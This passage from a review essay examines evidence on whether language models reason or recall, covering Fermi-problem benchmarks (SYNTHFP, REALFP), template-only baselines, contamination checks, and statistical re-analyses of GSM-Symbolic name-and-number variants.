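Sun and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each skill in a pair separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. The separate skills often improved greatly, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points, but most combinations gained 6 points or less. For instance, training the model to find greatest common divisors and to find the roots of polynomials brought no gain on problems that needed both skills.

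A little practice in combining skills may close some of the gap. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models that had seen two-part problems to solve problems with three to five parts, but it did not help models that had the individual skills and had never seen a combined problem. *Composition-RL* (2026) also reports that practice on two-part problems helps with three-part ones. However, *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. Nobody has fully explained the difference.

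*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies the crucial step as recognising that a problem is a combination and matching a skill to each part. This resembles the ability that separated the physicists from the undergraduates.

### Finding new methods

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model would abandon a practised method that no longer worked. In one case, the model practised solving polynomials by trying likely fractions as roots. The test then included x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which a substitution turns into a quadratic. Accuracy on tests of this kind stayed near zero in most settings. On one of them, about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% after it, which suggests that practice had made the model more likely to use the wrong method.

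*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the opposite result for a family of artificial problems designed to require an unfamiliar strategy. Reinforcement learning in stages raised the model's score to 100%. But the model found the strategy by practising on that family for rewards, which is easier than finding a method the first time a problem appears.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to remove a known method from three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained the models to stop giving information about a famous algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, then set a programming task that needed a solution as efficient as that algorithm. They did this for 20 algorithms, with 128 attempts for each combination of algorithm and hint level.

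| Model | Success with no hint | Success with step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 73.2% |

The models were much better at carrying out methods than at finding them. Without hints, no model recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms, although one model rediscovered Dijkstra's in 88% of attempts. The step-by-step hints describe the method, so success with them roughly measures e, how accurately a model applies a known template. Success without hints is closer to g, how often a model finds a method by itself.

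Both measures are imperfect. Some of the suppressed knowledge may remain, in which case some recoveries are recall. The suppression may also make a model less likely to explore ideas near the missing algorithm, which would make it look less inventive than it is. The models are also small, and Zhao and colleagues themselves point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems built on language models, which have found algorithms better than the best human-designed ones for some tasks.

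### Where the two views differ

If recall means storing whole solutions, a model that only recalls should fail on new templates and on problems longer than any it has seen, while a model that has learned a method could solve them. The models that Ye and colleagues trained succeeded on both kinds of problem, and the models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved on puzzles they could not have stored.

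If recall means storing templates, the two views lead to the same predictions about surface variants but different predictions about new combinations. When a held-out family needs two templates together, a model with a fixed set of templates should do little better than guess, while a model that can recognise and apply methods flexibly should often succeed. So far, small models tend to succeed after some practice in combining methods and fail without it, which partly supports each view.

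The learned-method view does not imply success on task families that need an entirely new method, since someone who relied only on schemas would fail on those too. The failures that Zhao and colleagues found are therefore evidence about the ability to invent methods, and they do not refute the claim that applying a known method is reasoning.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Suppose a model answers every question about balls and boxes correctly but also divides the volumes when the question is about flagpoles. Nwadike and colleagues would call its successes comprehension because it doesn't search for its steps, while Kempt and Lavie could call them brittle reasoning, even though both could predict exactly the same scores.

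An examiner can avoid the dispute by reporting separately how well a model applies, selects, combines and finds methods. The purpose of the test determines which of these abilities are important. For some purposes, it is enough to test whether the model can apply a method, because even a recalled method can be dangerous.

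## Whether skill on templated Fermi problems carries over to real ones

Learning a set of templates may not help a model answer questions that weren't generated from templates. Kalyan and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training T5 on SYNTHFP, a dataset they generated from templates, and testing it on REALFP, which they assembled from Fermi problems that people had written for quizzes, competitions and online forums. T5 is far weaker than current models, so its scores don't show how well those models would do. But Kalyan and colleagues chose which Fermi problems T5 was trained on, a control that later tests of commercial models on REALFP lack.

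### Real and synthetic problems

REALFP contains 928 problems on topics ranging from physics, such as how far the sea would rise if all the world's ice melted, to human habits, such as how many cigarettes people have smoked throughout history. Annotators wrote supporting facts and a worked solution for each problem. A typical solution breaks the question into two smaller ones, but 176 solutions go deeper, with up to ten smaller questions. Kalyan and colleagues describe each solution as only one possible approach, and warn that the facts aren't always accurate. They set aside 558 problems for testing and divided the rest equally between training and validation.

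SYNTHFP contains 10,000 problems, 8,000 of them used for training. They come from 12 templates written around recurring themes in REALFP and filled with about 500 objects from The Measure of Things, a website that lists sizes, weights and speeds.

| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| How many X fit in Y? | volume of Y ÷ volume of X |
| How many X have the same length as Y? | length of Y ÷ length of X |
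| How many X fit on Y? | area of Y ÷ area of X |
| Any of the three questions above, supposing that Y were half its size (three templates) | the same division, with a halving |
| How many Y contain the same information as k of X? | k × data in X ÷ data in Y |
| How long does X take to travel across Y? | length of Y ÷ speed of X |
| How many X make up k kilograms? | k ÷ mass of X |
| How many X can k of Y buy? | k × cost of Y ÷ cost of X |
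| How long does it take to digest k grams of X? | k × calories in X ÷ 65 |
| How much would k of X weigh if they were as dense as Y? | k × density of Y × volume of X |

Every formula uses only multiplication and division, and half of the templates compare the sizes of two objects. About half of the problems need an extra step because the solution gives one object's size relative to another's, such as the area of Indianapolis as a multiple of the area of the island of Nauru. The training and test problems share all 12 templates and draw on the same pool of objects, so T5's training covered every kind of question in the SYNTHFP test.

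### Programs, tasks and scores

Each solution is a short executable program. One REALFP problem asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The program multiplies 18 litres per student by 516 students and 7 days to get 65,016 litres. It also lists each smaller question with the fact that answers it, so a reader can follow the working.

Kalyan and colleagues set three tasks. In the easiest, the model receives the question and exactly the facts it needs. In the second, it receives 20 facts, including irrelevant ones from similar problems. In the third, it receives only the question and has to supply the facts itself. In each task, the model can state an answer directly or write a program for the researchers to run.

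Contestants in Fermi events at science olympiads get full marks for an answer of the right order of magnitude and lose a third of the marks for each order of magnitude beyond that. Kalyan and colleagues turned this rule into a continuous score:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate ÷ answer)| ÷ 3)

An exact answer scores 1. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2 scores 0.90, by a factor of 10 scores 0.67, and by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. Overestimates and underestimates count equally. Very different performances can produce the same average. A model would average 0.5 if it missed every answer by a factor of about 30, or if it got half exactly right and missed the other half by a factor of 1,000 or more.

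### What T5 carried over

The table gives T5's scores on test problems in the first and third tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on | With facts, direct answer | With facts, program | Without facts, direct answer | Without facts, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTHFP | SYNTHFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| SYNTHFP | REALFP | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| REALFP | REALFP | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
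| Both | REALFP | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

With the facts supplied, T5 got every new SYNTHFP problem right, but it scored only 0.14 on REALFP. Its success on the templated problems was evidently a poor predictor of its performance on real ones.

The drop exaggerates the failure to transfer, though, because REALFP was hard for T5 whatever its training data. Even after training on real problems, T5 scored only 0.18 when answering directly. Its scores with programs are a better comparison. Training on 185 real problems brought T5 to 0.36, while training on 8,000 synthetic ones brought it to 0.14. Adding the synthetic problems to the real ones left the score at 0.36.

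Part of even this gap may come from the format of the programs. A program that fails to run scores zero, so dividing the overall score by the share of programs that ran gives the average score for those that did. After synthetic training, 27% of programs ran, and these averaged 0.14 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.52. After training on real problems, 71% ran, and these averaged 0.36 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.51. The two versions of T5 therefore scored almost the same when their programs ran, and the gap came from how often that happened. This comparison may make the synthetic training look better than it was, since the programs that ran could have been for the easiest problems or for those closest to one of the 12 templates.

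*Navigating the Fermi Multiverse* (Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with two sizes of T5 and two of FLAN-T5, a version with extra training on instructions and worked solutions. When the models were given the facts, their programs scored 0.15 to 0.17 on REALFP after synthetic training and 0.34 to 0.49 after training on real problems. The main difference was again in how many programs ran: 26% to 39% after synthetic training and 62% to 86% after real training. The programs that ran averaged 0.43 to 0.62 after synthetic training and 0.49 to 0.57 after real training.

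Without the facts, T5's score for direct answers fell from 0.84 on SYNTHFP to 0.13 on REALFP. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering 1,000 to every REALFP question scores 0.22, so T5 did worse than a constant guess despite training on thousands of practice problems. Guessing 1,000 does this well because the scoring is lenient and many of the answers are moderate in size. According to Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a results page from a project building its own Fermi benchmark, 302 of 557 test answers lie between 1 and 1 million. A guess of 1,000 gets some credit on nearly all of those.

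One of the simpler models in the 2021 study did benefit from synthetic practice. This small network took in a numerical encoding of the question and produced a single number. It scored 0.13 on REALFP after training on real problems, 0.29 after synthetic ones and 0.32 after both. Since it could not write out a solution, it probably learned which words tend to go with large and small answers. It would learn that better from 8,000 synthetic examples than from 185 real ones, even though the synthetic ones came from only 12 templates.

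### Programs that run but give wrong answers

On SYNTHFP without the facts, all of T5's programs ran, but they scored only 0.18. Kalyan and colleagues call a program "valid" if running it produces a number, even if the number is wildly wrong and the smaller questions in the program are nonsense. One of T5's programs for a REALFP problem included the question "What is the cost of US?", and another gave the population of a city in seconds squared.

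T5 had clearly learned the SYNTHFP formulas, since its programs scored 1.00 when it had the facts. Without the facts, it had to supply each size itself, and wrong sizes led to wrong answers, as with the jelly beans and the bucket. Problems that gave one object's size relative to another's added another chance for error. To answer directly, T5 needed only a sense of how large the result should be, which it could presumably learn from thousands of training answers about the same objects. That would explain why its direct answers scored 0.84, which corresponds to being off by a factor of about three.

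A meaningless program could also score well on REALFP. To estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5's program multiplied 10,000 people in the air by "10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, is close to the reference answer of 85,090 and scored 0.98. The jelly-bean program scored 0 even though its method was correct.

### What a template scores by itself

An examiner can find out how much of a score a template could earn without judgement by running a simple program that applies the template to every question without checking whether it fits. The program's score is called the template-only baseline. Two invented examples show how this baseline can separate useful questions from useless ones.

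Suppose a test asks how many basketballs fit in a bus with 49 cubic metres of empty space. At 7 litres per ball, the template of dividing one volume by the other gives 7,000. The true figure is about 4,500 because there are gaps between the balls. The template's answer is too high by a factor of 1.56, so it scores 1 − log₁₀(1.56) ÷ 3, or 0.94.

Now suppose the test asks how many people fit in a concert hall, meaning how large an audience it holds. Dividing the hall's volume of 20,000 cubic metres by a person's volume of about 0.07 cubic metres gives roughly 286,000. The hall seats 2,000, so the template's answer is too high by a factor of 143 and scores 0.28.

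The basketball question is nearly useless as a test of judgement, because a model that allows for the gaps can score at most 0.06 more than one that doesn't. An ordinary error can easily outweigh that gain. A model that allows for the gaps but overestimates the size of the bus by a factor of two scores 0.90, less than the template with the correct volumes. On the hall question, the same model would still score 0.90 after a twofold error, while the template scores 0.28.

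A test made up mostly of basketball questions can therefore produce high scores that mean little. With 90 questions like the one about basketballs and 10 like the one about the hall, the baseline is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.28, or about 0.87. A model that scores 0.90 looks strong, but it has gained only about a fifth of what the template left available:

(score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline) = (0.90 − 0.874) ÷ (1 − 0.874) ≈ 0.21

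Examiners could also report scores separately for questions the template solves and questions it doesn't. They should keep some of the first kind, because otherwise a model could do well by never dividing. The comparison is fair only if the model and the baseline have the same facts. Otherwise a model with good judgement could score below the baseline just because it lacks a fact such as the size of a bus.

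SYNTHFP can't measure this kind of judgement, because its reference answers come from the formulas. A program that applied the 12 formulas to the dataset's own figures would score 1.00. If the two invented questions were in SYNTHFP, their reference answers would be 7,000 and 286,000. A model that allowed for the gaps would score 0.94 on the first, less than a model that ignored them, and one that gave the hall's real capacity would score 0.28 on the second. The published formulas also seem to contain an error. The three templates that suppose Y is half its size halve X instead, which makes the answer four times too large. This may be only a misprint, but if the dataset has the same error, T5 could get a perfect score only by reproducing it.

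A low baseline does not guarantee a good question, because the reference answer may be wrong or another familiar template may solve the problem. The hall's capacity is roughly its floor area divided by the area per seat, and SYNTHFP has a template for that, "How many X fit on Y?" The hall question therefore tests whether a model can select the right template despite the words "fit in", not whether it can invent a method. To find questions that require a new method, an examiner would have to run every common template and keep the questions that all of them get wrong.

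The Fermi score also limits which questions an examiner can use. It depends on the logarithm of the estimate divided by the answer, so it is undefined when the answer is zero. The question about 15-metre flagpoles in a school bus, where the template fails most clearly, has an answer of zero and would need a different scoring rule.

Kalyan and colleagues compared T5 with a constant and with the small network, neither of which applies a template. The closest result to a template-only baseline for REALFP is T5's score after synthetic training, when the only Fermi problems it had trained on came from the 12 templates. That score, 0.14, suggests that the templates don't solve most of REALFP, but it probably underestimates how much they can solve, because so many of T5's programs failed to run. A better baseline would be a hand-written program that matches each REALFP question to the closest template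 and uses the annotators' facts.

### Later scores on REALFP

Larger models have improved on these results, though differences in method make the scores hard to compare. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on 286 of the training and validation problems, giving it worked examples, Wikipedia search results and the units of the answer. Rahgouy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for direct answers to the test problems, with no examples.

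Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, used 556 of the test problems after dropping two with inaccurate reference answers. They compared three levels of prompt, from one with no instructions to one that described the structure and standard of the desired answer. The models wrote the prompts.

Sentinel's results date from May 2026. The page describes the model only as a "frontier LLM". Sentinel gave the model no examples, asked it to show its reasoning and scored its answers to 557 test problems.

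| Study | Model | Score without the annotators' facts |
|---|---|---|
| Kalyan and colleagues, 2021 | T5, trained on REALFP | 0.21 |
| Yoran and colleagues, 2023 | code-davinci-002 with web search | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| Rahgouy and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.22 |
| Rahgouy and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3 70B | 0.44 to 0.47 |
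| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Sentinel, 2026 | Unnamed frontier model | 0.61 |

Scores evidently depend a great deal on the set-up. GPT-4 did no better than the constant in one study, while GPT-4 Turbo scored more than twice as much in another, even with no instructions in its prompt. The researchers used different versions of the model and asked for answers in different ways, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. When Rahgouy and colleagues supplied the facts, GPT-4's score rose from 0.22 to 0.66 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.29 to 0.72. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding the facts or working out which ones to look for.

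Yoran and colleagues had code-davinci-002 attempt each problem five times. Taking the most common answer scored 0.38, the same as a single attempt, and having the model review all five attempts scored 0.39. Choosing the attempt closest to the reference answer would have scored 0.65. The model often came much closer in one attempt than in the others but could not identify which one. Choosing this way would also raise the score of a model that was guessing, so not all of the difference reflects hidden ability.

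Liu and colleagues also reported that models scored higher on the 252 problems GPT-3.5 Turbo had classified as clear, neutral and concise than on the other 304. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was 0.07 to 0.15. The figures for the other two models are inconsistent. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's best overall score was 0.500, but its scores of 0.568 on the clear problems and 0.499 on the rest would give an overall score of 0.530.

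As of December 2026, nobody has published a reliable REALFP score for a frontier model. Sentinel's 0.61 is the closest, but the model is unnamed, so nobody can repeat the test. According to the page, some low scores also come from faulty reference answers, including one based on a physics formula that doesn't apply, and no completed reviews of the answers are listed. These faults probably don't account for most of the shortfall. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which tested 15 open models but no frontier ones, flagged 29 of 529 reference answers as suspect. A model that scored 0 on all 29 could still average 0.95.

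Sentinel's median score was 0.74, so half of its answers were within a factor of about six of the reference. The number of steps in the reference solution made almost no difference, with average scores of 0.61 for problems with one or two steps and 0.60 for those with five or more. If breaking a problem down were the main difficulty, problems with more steps should have been harder, although the model may have found shorter solutions than the annotators did. Scores varied more with the size of the answer, averaging 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 for those above a billion and 0.39 for those below 1.

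An answer to a different question shows how one wrong fact can cause an error of about this size. Sentinel (2026) wrote 29 new Fermi questions with sourced solutions, one of which asks what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's production of concrete would fill. A model correctly divided one volume by the other, and its estimate of the canyon's volume was close to the official figure. But its answer was about a sixth of the reference, which would score 0.74. Nearly all of the error came from its assumption that the world produces 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes of concrete a year. By the reference solution, the figure is nearer 28 billion, and the world produces about 4 billion tonnes of cement alone, so the model may have confused the two.

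### Whether models have seen the answers

Item contamination is a serious possibility for every recent model. Kalyan and colleagues took the REALFP questions and answers from public web pages and put the whole dataset, including the solutions, online in 2021. Sentinel's page shows no check for contamination.

The scores are evidence against wholesale memorization. A model that reproduced all the reference answers from memory would score close to 1, but the frontier model averaged 0.61. It could still have memorized some of the answers, and it could also have read other discussions of the same problems, which would improve its estimates without giving it the exact reference answers.

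The faulty reference answers could help show whether a model had seen the dataset. One REALFP problem asks how many lives a worldwide rule on wearing face masks in public would save in an average year. The reference solution adds 7 million deaths from air pollution to 41,000 from second-hand smoke and gets 7,041,000, which assumes that masks would prevent all of these deaths. A model working from scratch would be very unlikely to arrive at that number. If a model did give it, or matched several other strange answers to three or four digits, it had almost certainly seen the dataset. Examiners would need to look at the answers themselves, because an exact match gets only a slightly higher Fermi score than a near miss.

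New questions avoid the problem only for a while. Sentinel has published its questions on an open web page, at least one with its full solution, so future models may have them in their training data too.

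## Whether scores fall when only names and numbers change

Changing the names and numbers in a published question is an easy way to get one that no model has seen. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this to 100 school math problems from the GSM8K test set and tested 25 models on the new versions. Most of the models did worse, and the researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The models are now old, but people still cite the paper as evidence that language models solve problems by recall.

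### A templated problem

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube holds 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made this problem a template by replacing the name, the relative and the numbers with variables. The blocks, animals and rings can each number from 5 to 100, the balls from 85 to 200, and the total from 100 to 500, as long as the four kinds of toy add up to the total. In one variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, and a tube of balls brings her total to 238 toys, so the tube held 238 − (71 + 47 + 30) = 90 balls.

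*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports a later test in which a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, got this variant wrong. The model picked out the right quantities but added the three numbers incorrectly, getting 158, and then subtracted 238 from that sum instead of subtracting the sum from 238. The result was −80, and the model answered that the problem contained an error. A wrong answer to a variant can thus come from mistakes in carrying out a partly correct method.

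Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each problem, for a total of 5,000 questions. They checked ten variants of each problem by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Every prompt began with the same eight worked examples.

### The reported drops

Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted drops ranging from 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. These figures compare the variants with the whole GSM8K test of 1,319 questions. It is fairer to compare the variants with the 100 original problems alone, and a few models did slightly better on the variants than on those. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

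For some models, the researchers also changed the names and the numbers separately.

| Model | Original problems | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
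| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |

Changing only the names did not lower the average score. These six models averaged 84.5% on the original problems, 85.8% with new names, 82.3% with new numbers, and 79.3% with both. But changing names is a weak test for recall because the answer stays the same. A model that had memorized "14" as the answer to the toy problem could still give it if Sophie became Valeria.

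The paper's full results also seem to contain copying errors. Five pairs of related models have identical mean scores and standard deviations on the variants. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version both score 25.6%, though they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The duplicates include the largest fall in the paper, 24.4 points for Gemma-7b, and the largest rise, 13.6 points for Llama3-8b. When Długosz and colleagues ran the test again, Gemma-7b's score fell by 0.3 points and Llama3-8b's fell by 7.6.

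### Extra steps and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions that are easier or harder than the standard one. In one standard problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The easier version removes a clause. A harder version lowers the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. The hardest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. The two harder versions are not surface variants, since the solution to the standard problem would still give $31.

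The last version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | One clause fewer | Standard | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
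|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The small models did much worse as the problems got longer, and their scores varied more between sets of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took both trends as signs of pattern matching. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disagreed in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), pointing out that right-or-wrong scores always vary most when accuracy is near 50%, so the extra variation follows from the lower accuracy. Longer problems also give a model more chances to make mistakes. Mistakes at a constant rate don't quite fit the figures, though. One extra clause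 reduced Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy to 0.86 times its previous level, and a second clause with the same effect would have left it at 59%, well above the 42% it scored. The second clause may have been harder, since the discount in the phone problem needs both a comparison and a calculation.

Irrelevant clauses had the largest effect, lowering accuracy to 17.5 to 65.7 points below the GSM8K score. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was statistically significant for every model. Showing a model eight solved variants of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, barely helped Phi-3-medium or Llama3-8b-instruct. But it raised the much weaker Gemma2b from 4.7% to 48.3%, perhaps because that model copied the worked solutions more closely.

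These falls show poor reasoning only if the added clauses really are irrelevant. Someone who hears that five kiwis were small might fairly wonder why the question mentions it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a test of this on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The GSM-NoOp questions were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses for the test. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses a reasonable solver could safely ignore, and kept only 117. With those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no fall.

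One clause that GPT-5.5 kept mentions a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. One that it rejected says 3 of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed" and counted for fewer points, which plainly could change the answer. The experiment is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original fall, but the filter may have removed too many clauses. Because a language model chose the clauses, it may have kept the ones that language models can easily ignore. Claude Opus often disagreed with GPT-5.5 and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the fall was negligible with its selection too. Nobody has reported how well people do on the same questions, which would be the natural standard for ambiguity.

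### Why 50 variants are not 50 problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated their 5,000 questions as 50 tests of 100 questions and compared the 50 scores with the score on the original questions. For Gemma2-9b-it, the 50 scores average 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0. The standard error of that average is 3.0 ÷ √50, or about 0.4 points, so the original score of 87% is almost 19 standard errors above the average.

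This calculation treats the 87% as exact, but it comes from only 100 questions. Its standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 100), or about 3.4 points, and including it reduces the gap to roughly two standard errors. More variants would not reduce this error, because it comes from the small number of original questions.

Allowing for uncertainty in both scores, Ivanova and colleagues found that 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of these four, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, have the duplicated scores, so this count is unreliable. Pooling the models gave weak evidence of a general fall in scores.

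In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions themselves. They argue that someone who truly understands a school problem will solve every renamed version of it, so any inconsistency counts against a model. This is a reasonable standard for consistency, but it is less useful for detecting recall, because a model that works out every answer but sometimes makes mistakes will also be inconsistent.

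Results on variants of one problem are also correlated, as in any task family. In Długosz and colleagues' data, Gemma-2-27b-it got either every version right or every version wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. If its results had been independent, its accuracy of about 88% would have led to this for well under one template in 100. The effective sample size is therefore far below 5,000.

Długosz and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty. It estimates how much the chance of a right answer changes between an original and its variants after allowing for the fact that some templates are harder than others. In symbols,

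log-odds of a right answer = α + β·V + u

where V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, u is how much easier or harder that template is than average for the model, and β is the effect of being a variant. The odds ratio is e^β. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds halve, for example from 4 to 1 (80% accuracy) to 2 to 1 (67%). To see how certain β was, they refitted the model 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with replacement and keeping all the questions from a template together.

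### Results for 20 open models

Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the 21 open models. Considered individually, eight scored significantly lower on the variants and none scored significantly higher.

| Model | Original problems | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for larger numbers | Still significant after allowing for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
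| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

With 20 models, about one score change would seem significant by chance even if the new names and numbers had no effect. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

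However, a non-significant change does not prove that nothing changed, because a hundred originals are too few to detect a modest change in one model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, slightly more than Mathstral did, but narrowly missed the threshold for significance. For Gemma-2-27b-it, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, so the data fit anything from a steep fall to a clear improvement.

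The overall pattern is also more consistent than one would guess from eight out of 20. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average fall was 5.3 points. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least 19 would fall about once in 50,000 tries. The scores were not independent, because many of the models are related and all answered the same 100 originals. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the variants really were a little harder for most of these models.

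### Larger numbers

One reason is that the variants contain larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy template can't produce the original problem it was made from, because that problem's total of 62 and answer of 14 are both below the permitted ranges. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the originals with those in the variants and found that the variants' numbers were clearly larger overall.

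They measured the load on a model's arithmetic by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, γ is about 5.1. For Valeria's version, with 71, 47, 30 and 238, it is about 7.4. Phi-3.5-mini's odds of a right answer fell by 26% for each extra unit of γ. The 2.2 extra units in Valeria's version would therefore cut the odds roughly in half, lowering accuracy from 90% to about 82%.

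When Długosz and colleagues added γ to the mixed model, four of the eight significant effects lost significance. That alone doesn't show that large numbers fully explain those four effects. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, which took the result just across the significance threshold. The case that large numbers explain the effect is stronger for Phi-3.5-mini, where the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

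Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the numbers in their variants were too small to make the arithmetic difficult. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But small differences add up over several steps. If a solution has four equations, these rates imply at least one error in 4.3% of GSM8K solutions and 6.6% of solutions to variants. That would account for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

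### Other prompts

Models can also depend on the exact format of a prompt. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight worked examples in four other formats and retested the eight affected models. Two of the new prompts used ordinary text, one with headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran.

Five of the eight models showed no significant effect with any of the new prompts. The exceptions were phi-2 with both text prompts, gemma-2b with the plainer text prompt, and Phi-3.5-mini with the plainer code prompt, where the result barely reached significance.

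The effect disappeared for different reasons in different models. With the plainer code prompt, phi-2's accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its accuracy on the originals. It could evidently identify the operations that most of the problems needed, and much of its earlier fall, the largest in the study, came from errors in carrying them out. With the new text prompts, Llama-3-8B often gave no answer, so the absence of a gap there means little.

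For Phi-3.5-mini, the plainer text prompt closed the gap mainly by lowering accuracy on the originals, which fell from 87% to 73%, while accuracy on the variants fell from 79% to 73%. This could support the recall view, because the standard GSM8K prompt might help a model retrieve GSM8K problems it has memorized, and an unfamiliar format might remove that advantage. Długosz and colleagues suggest something similar for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, because they could find no explanation except patterns learned in training, though they add that extreme sensitivity to format is also possible.

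The re-evaluation weakens the claim that new names and numbers expose a general failure of reasoning. It doesn't address the larger drops in score on the harder versions, because it left out the questions with extra steps or irrelevant clauses. It also left out the four OpenAI models and all models released after the original paper.

### What a steady score rules out

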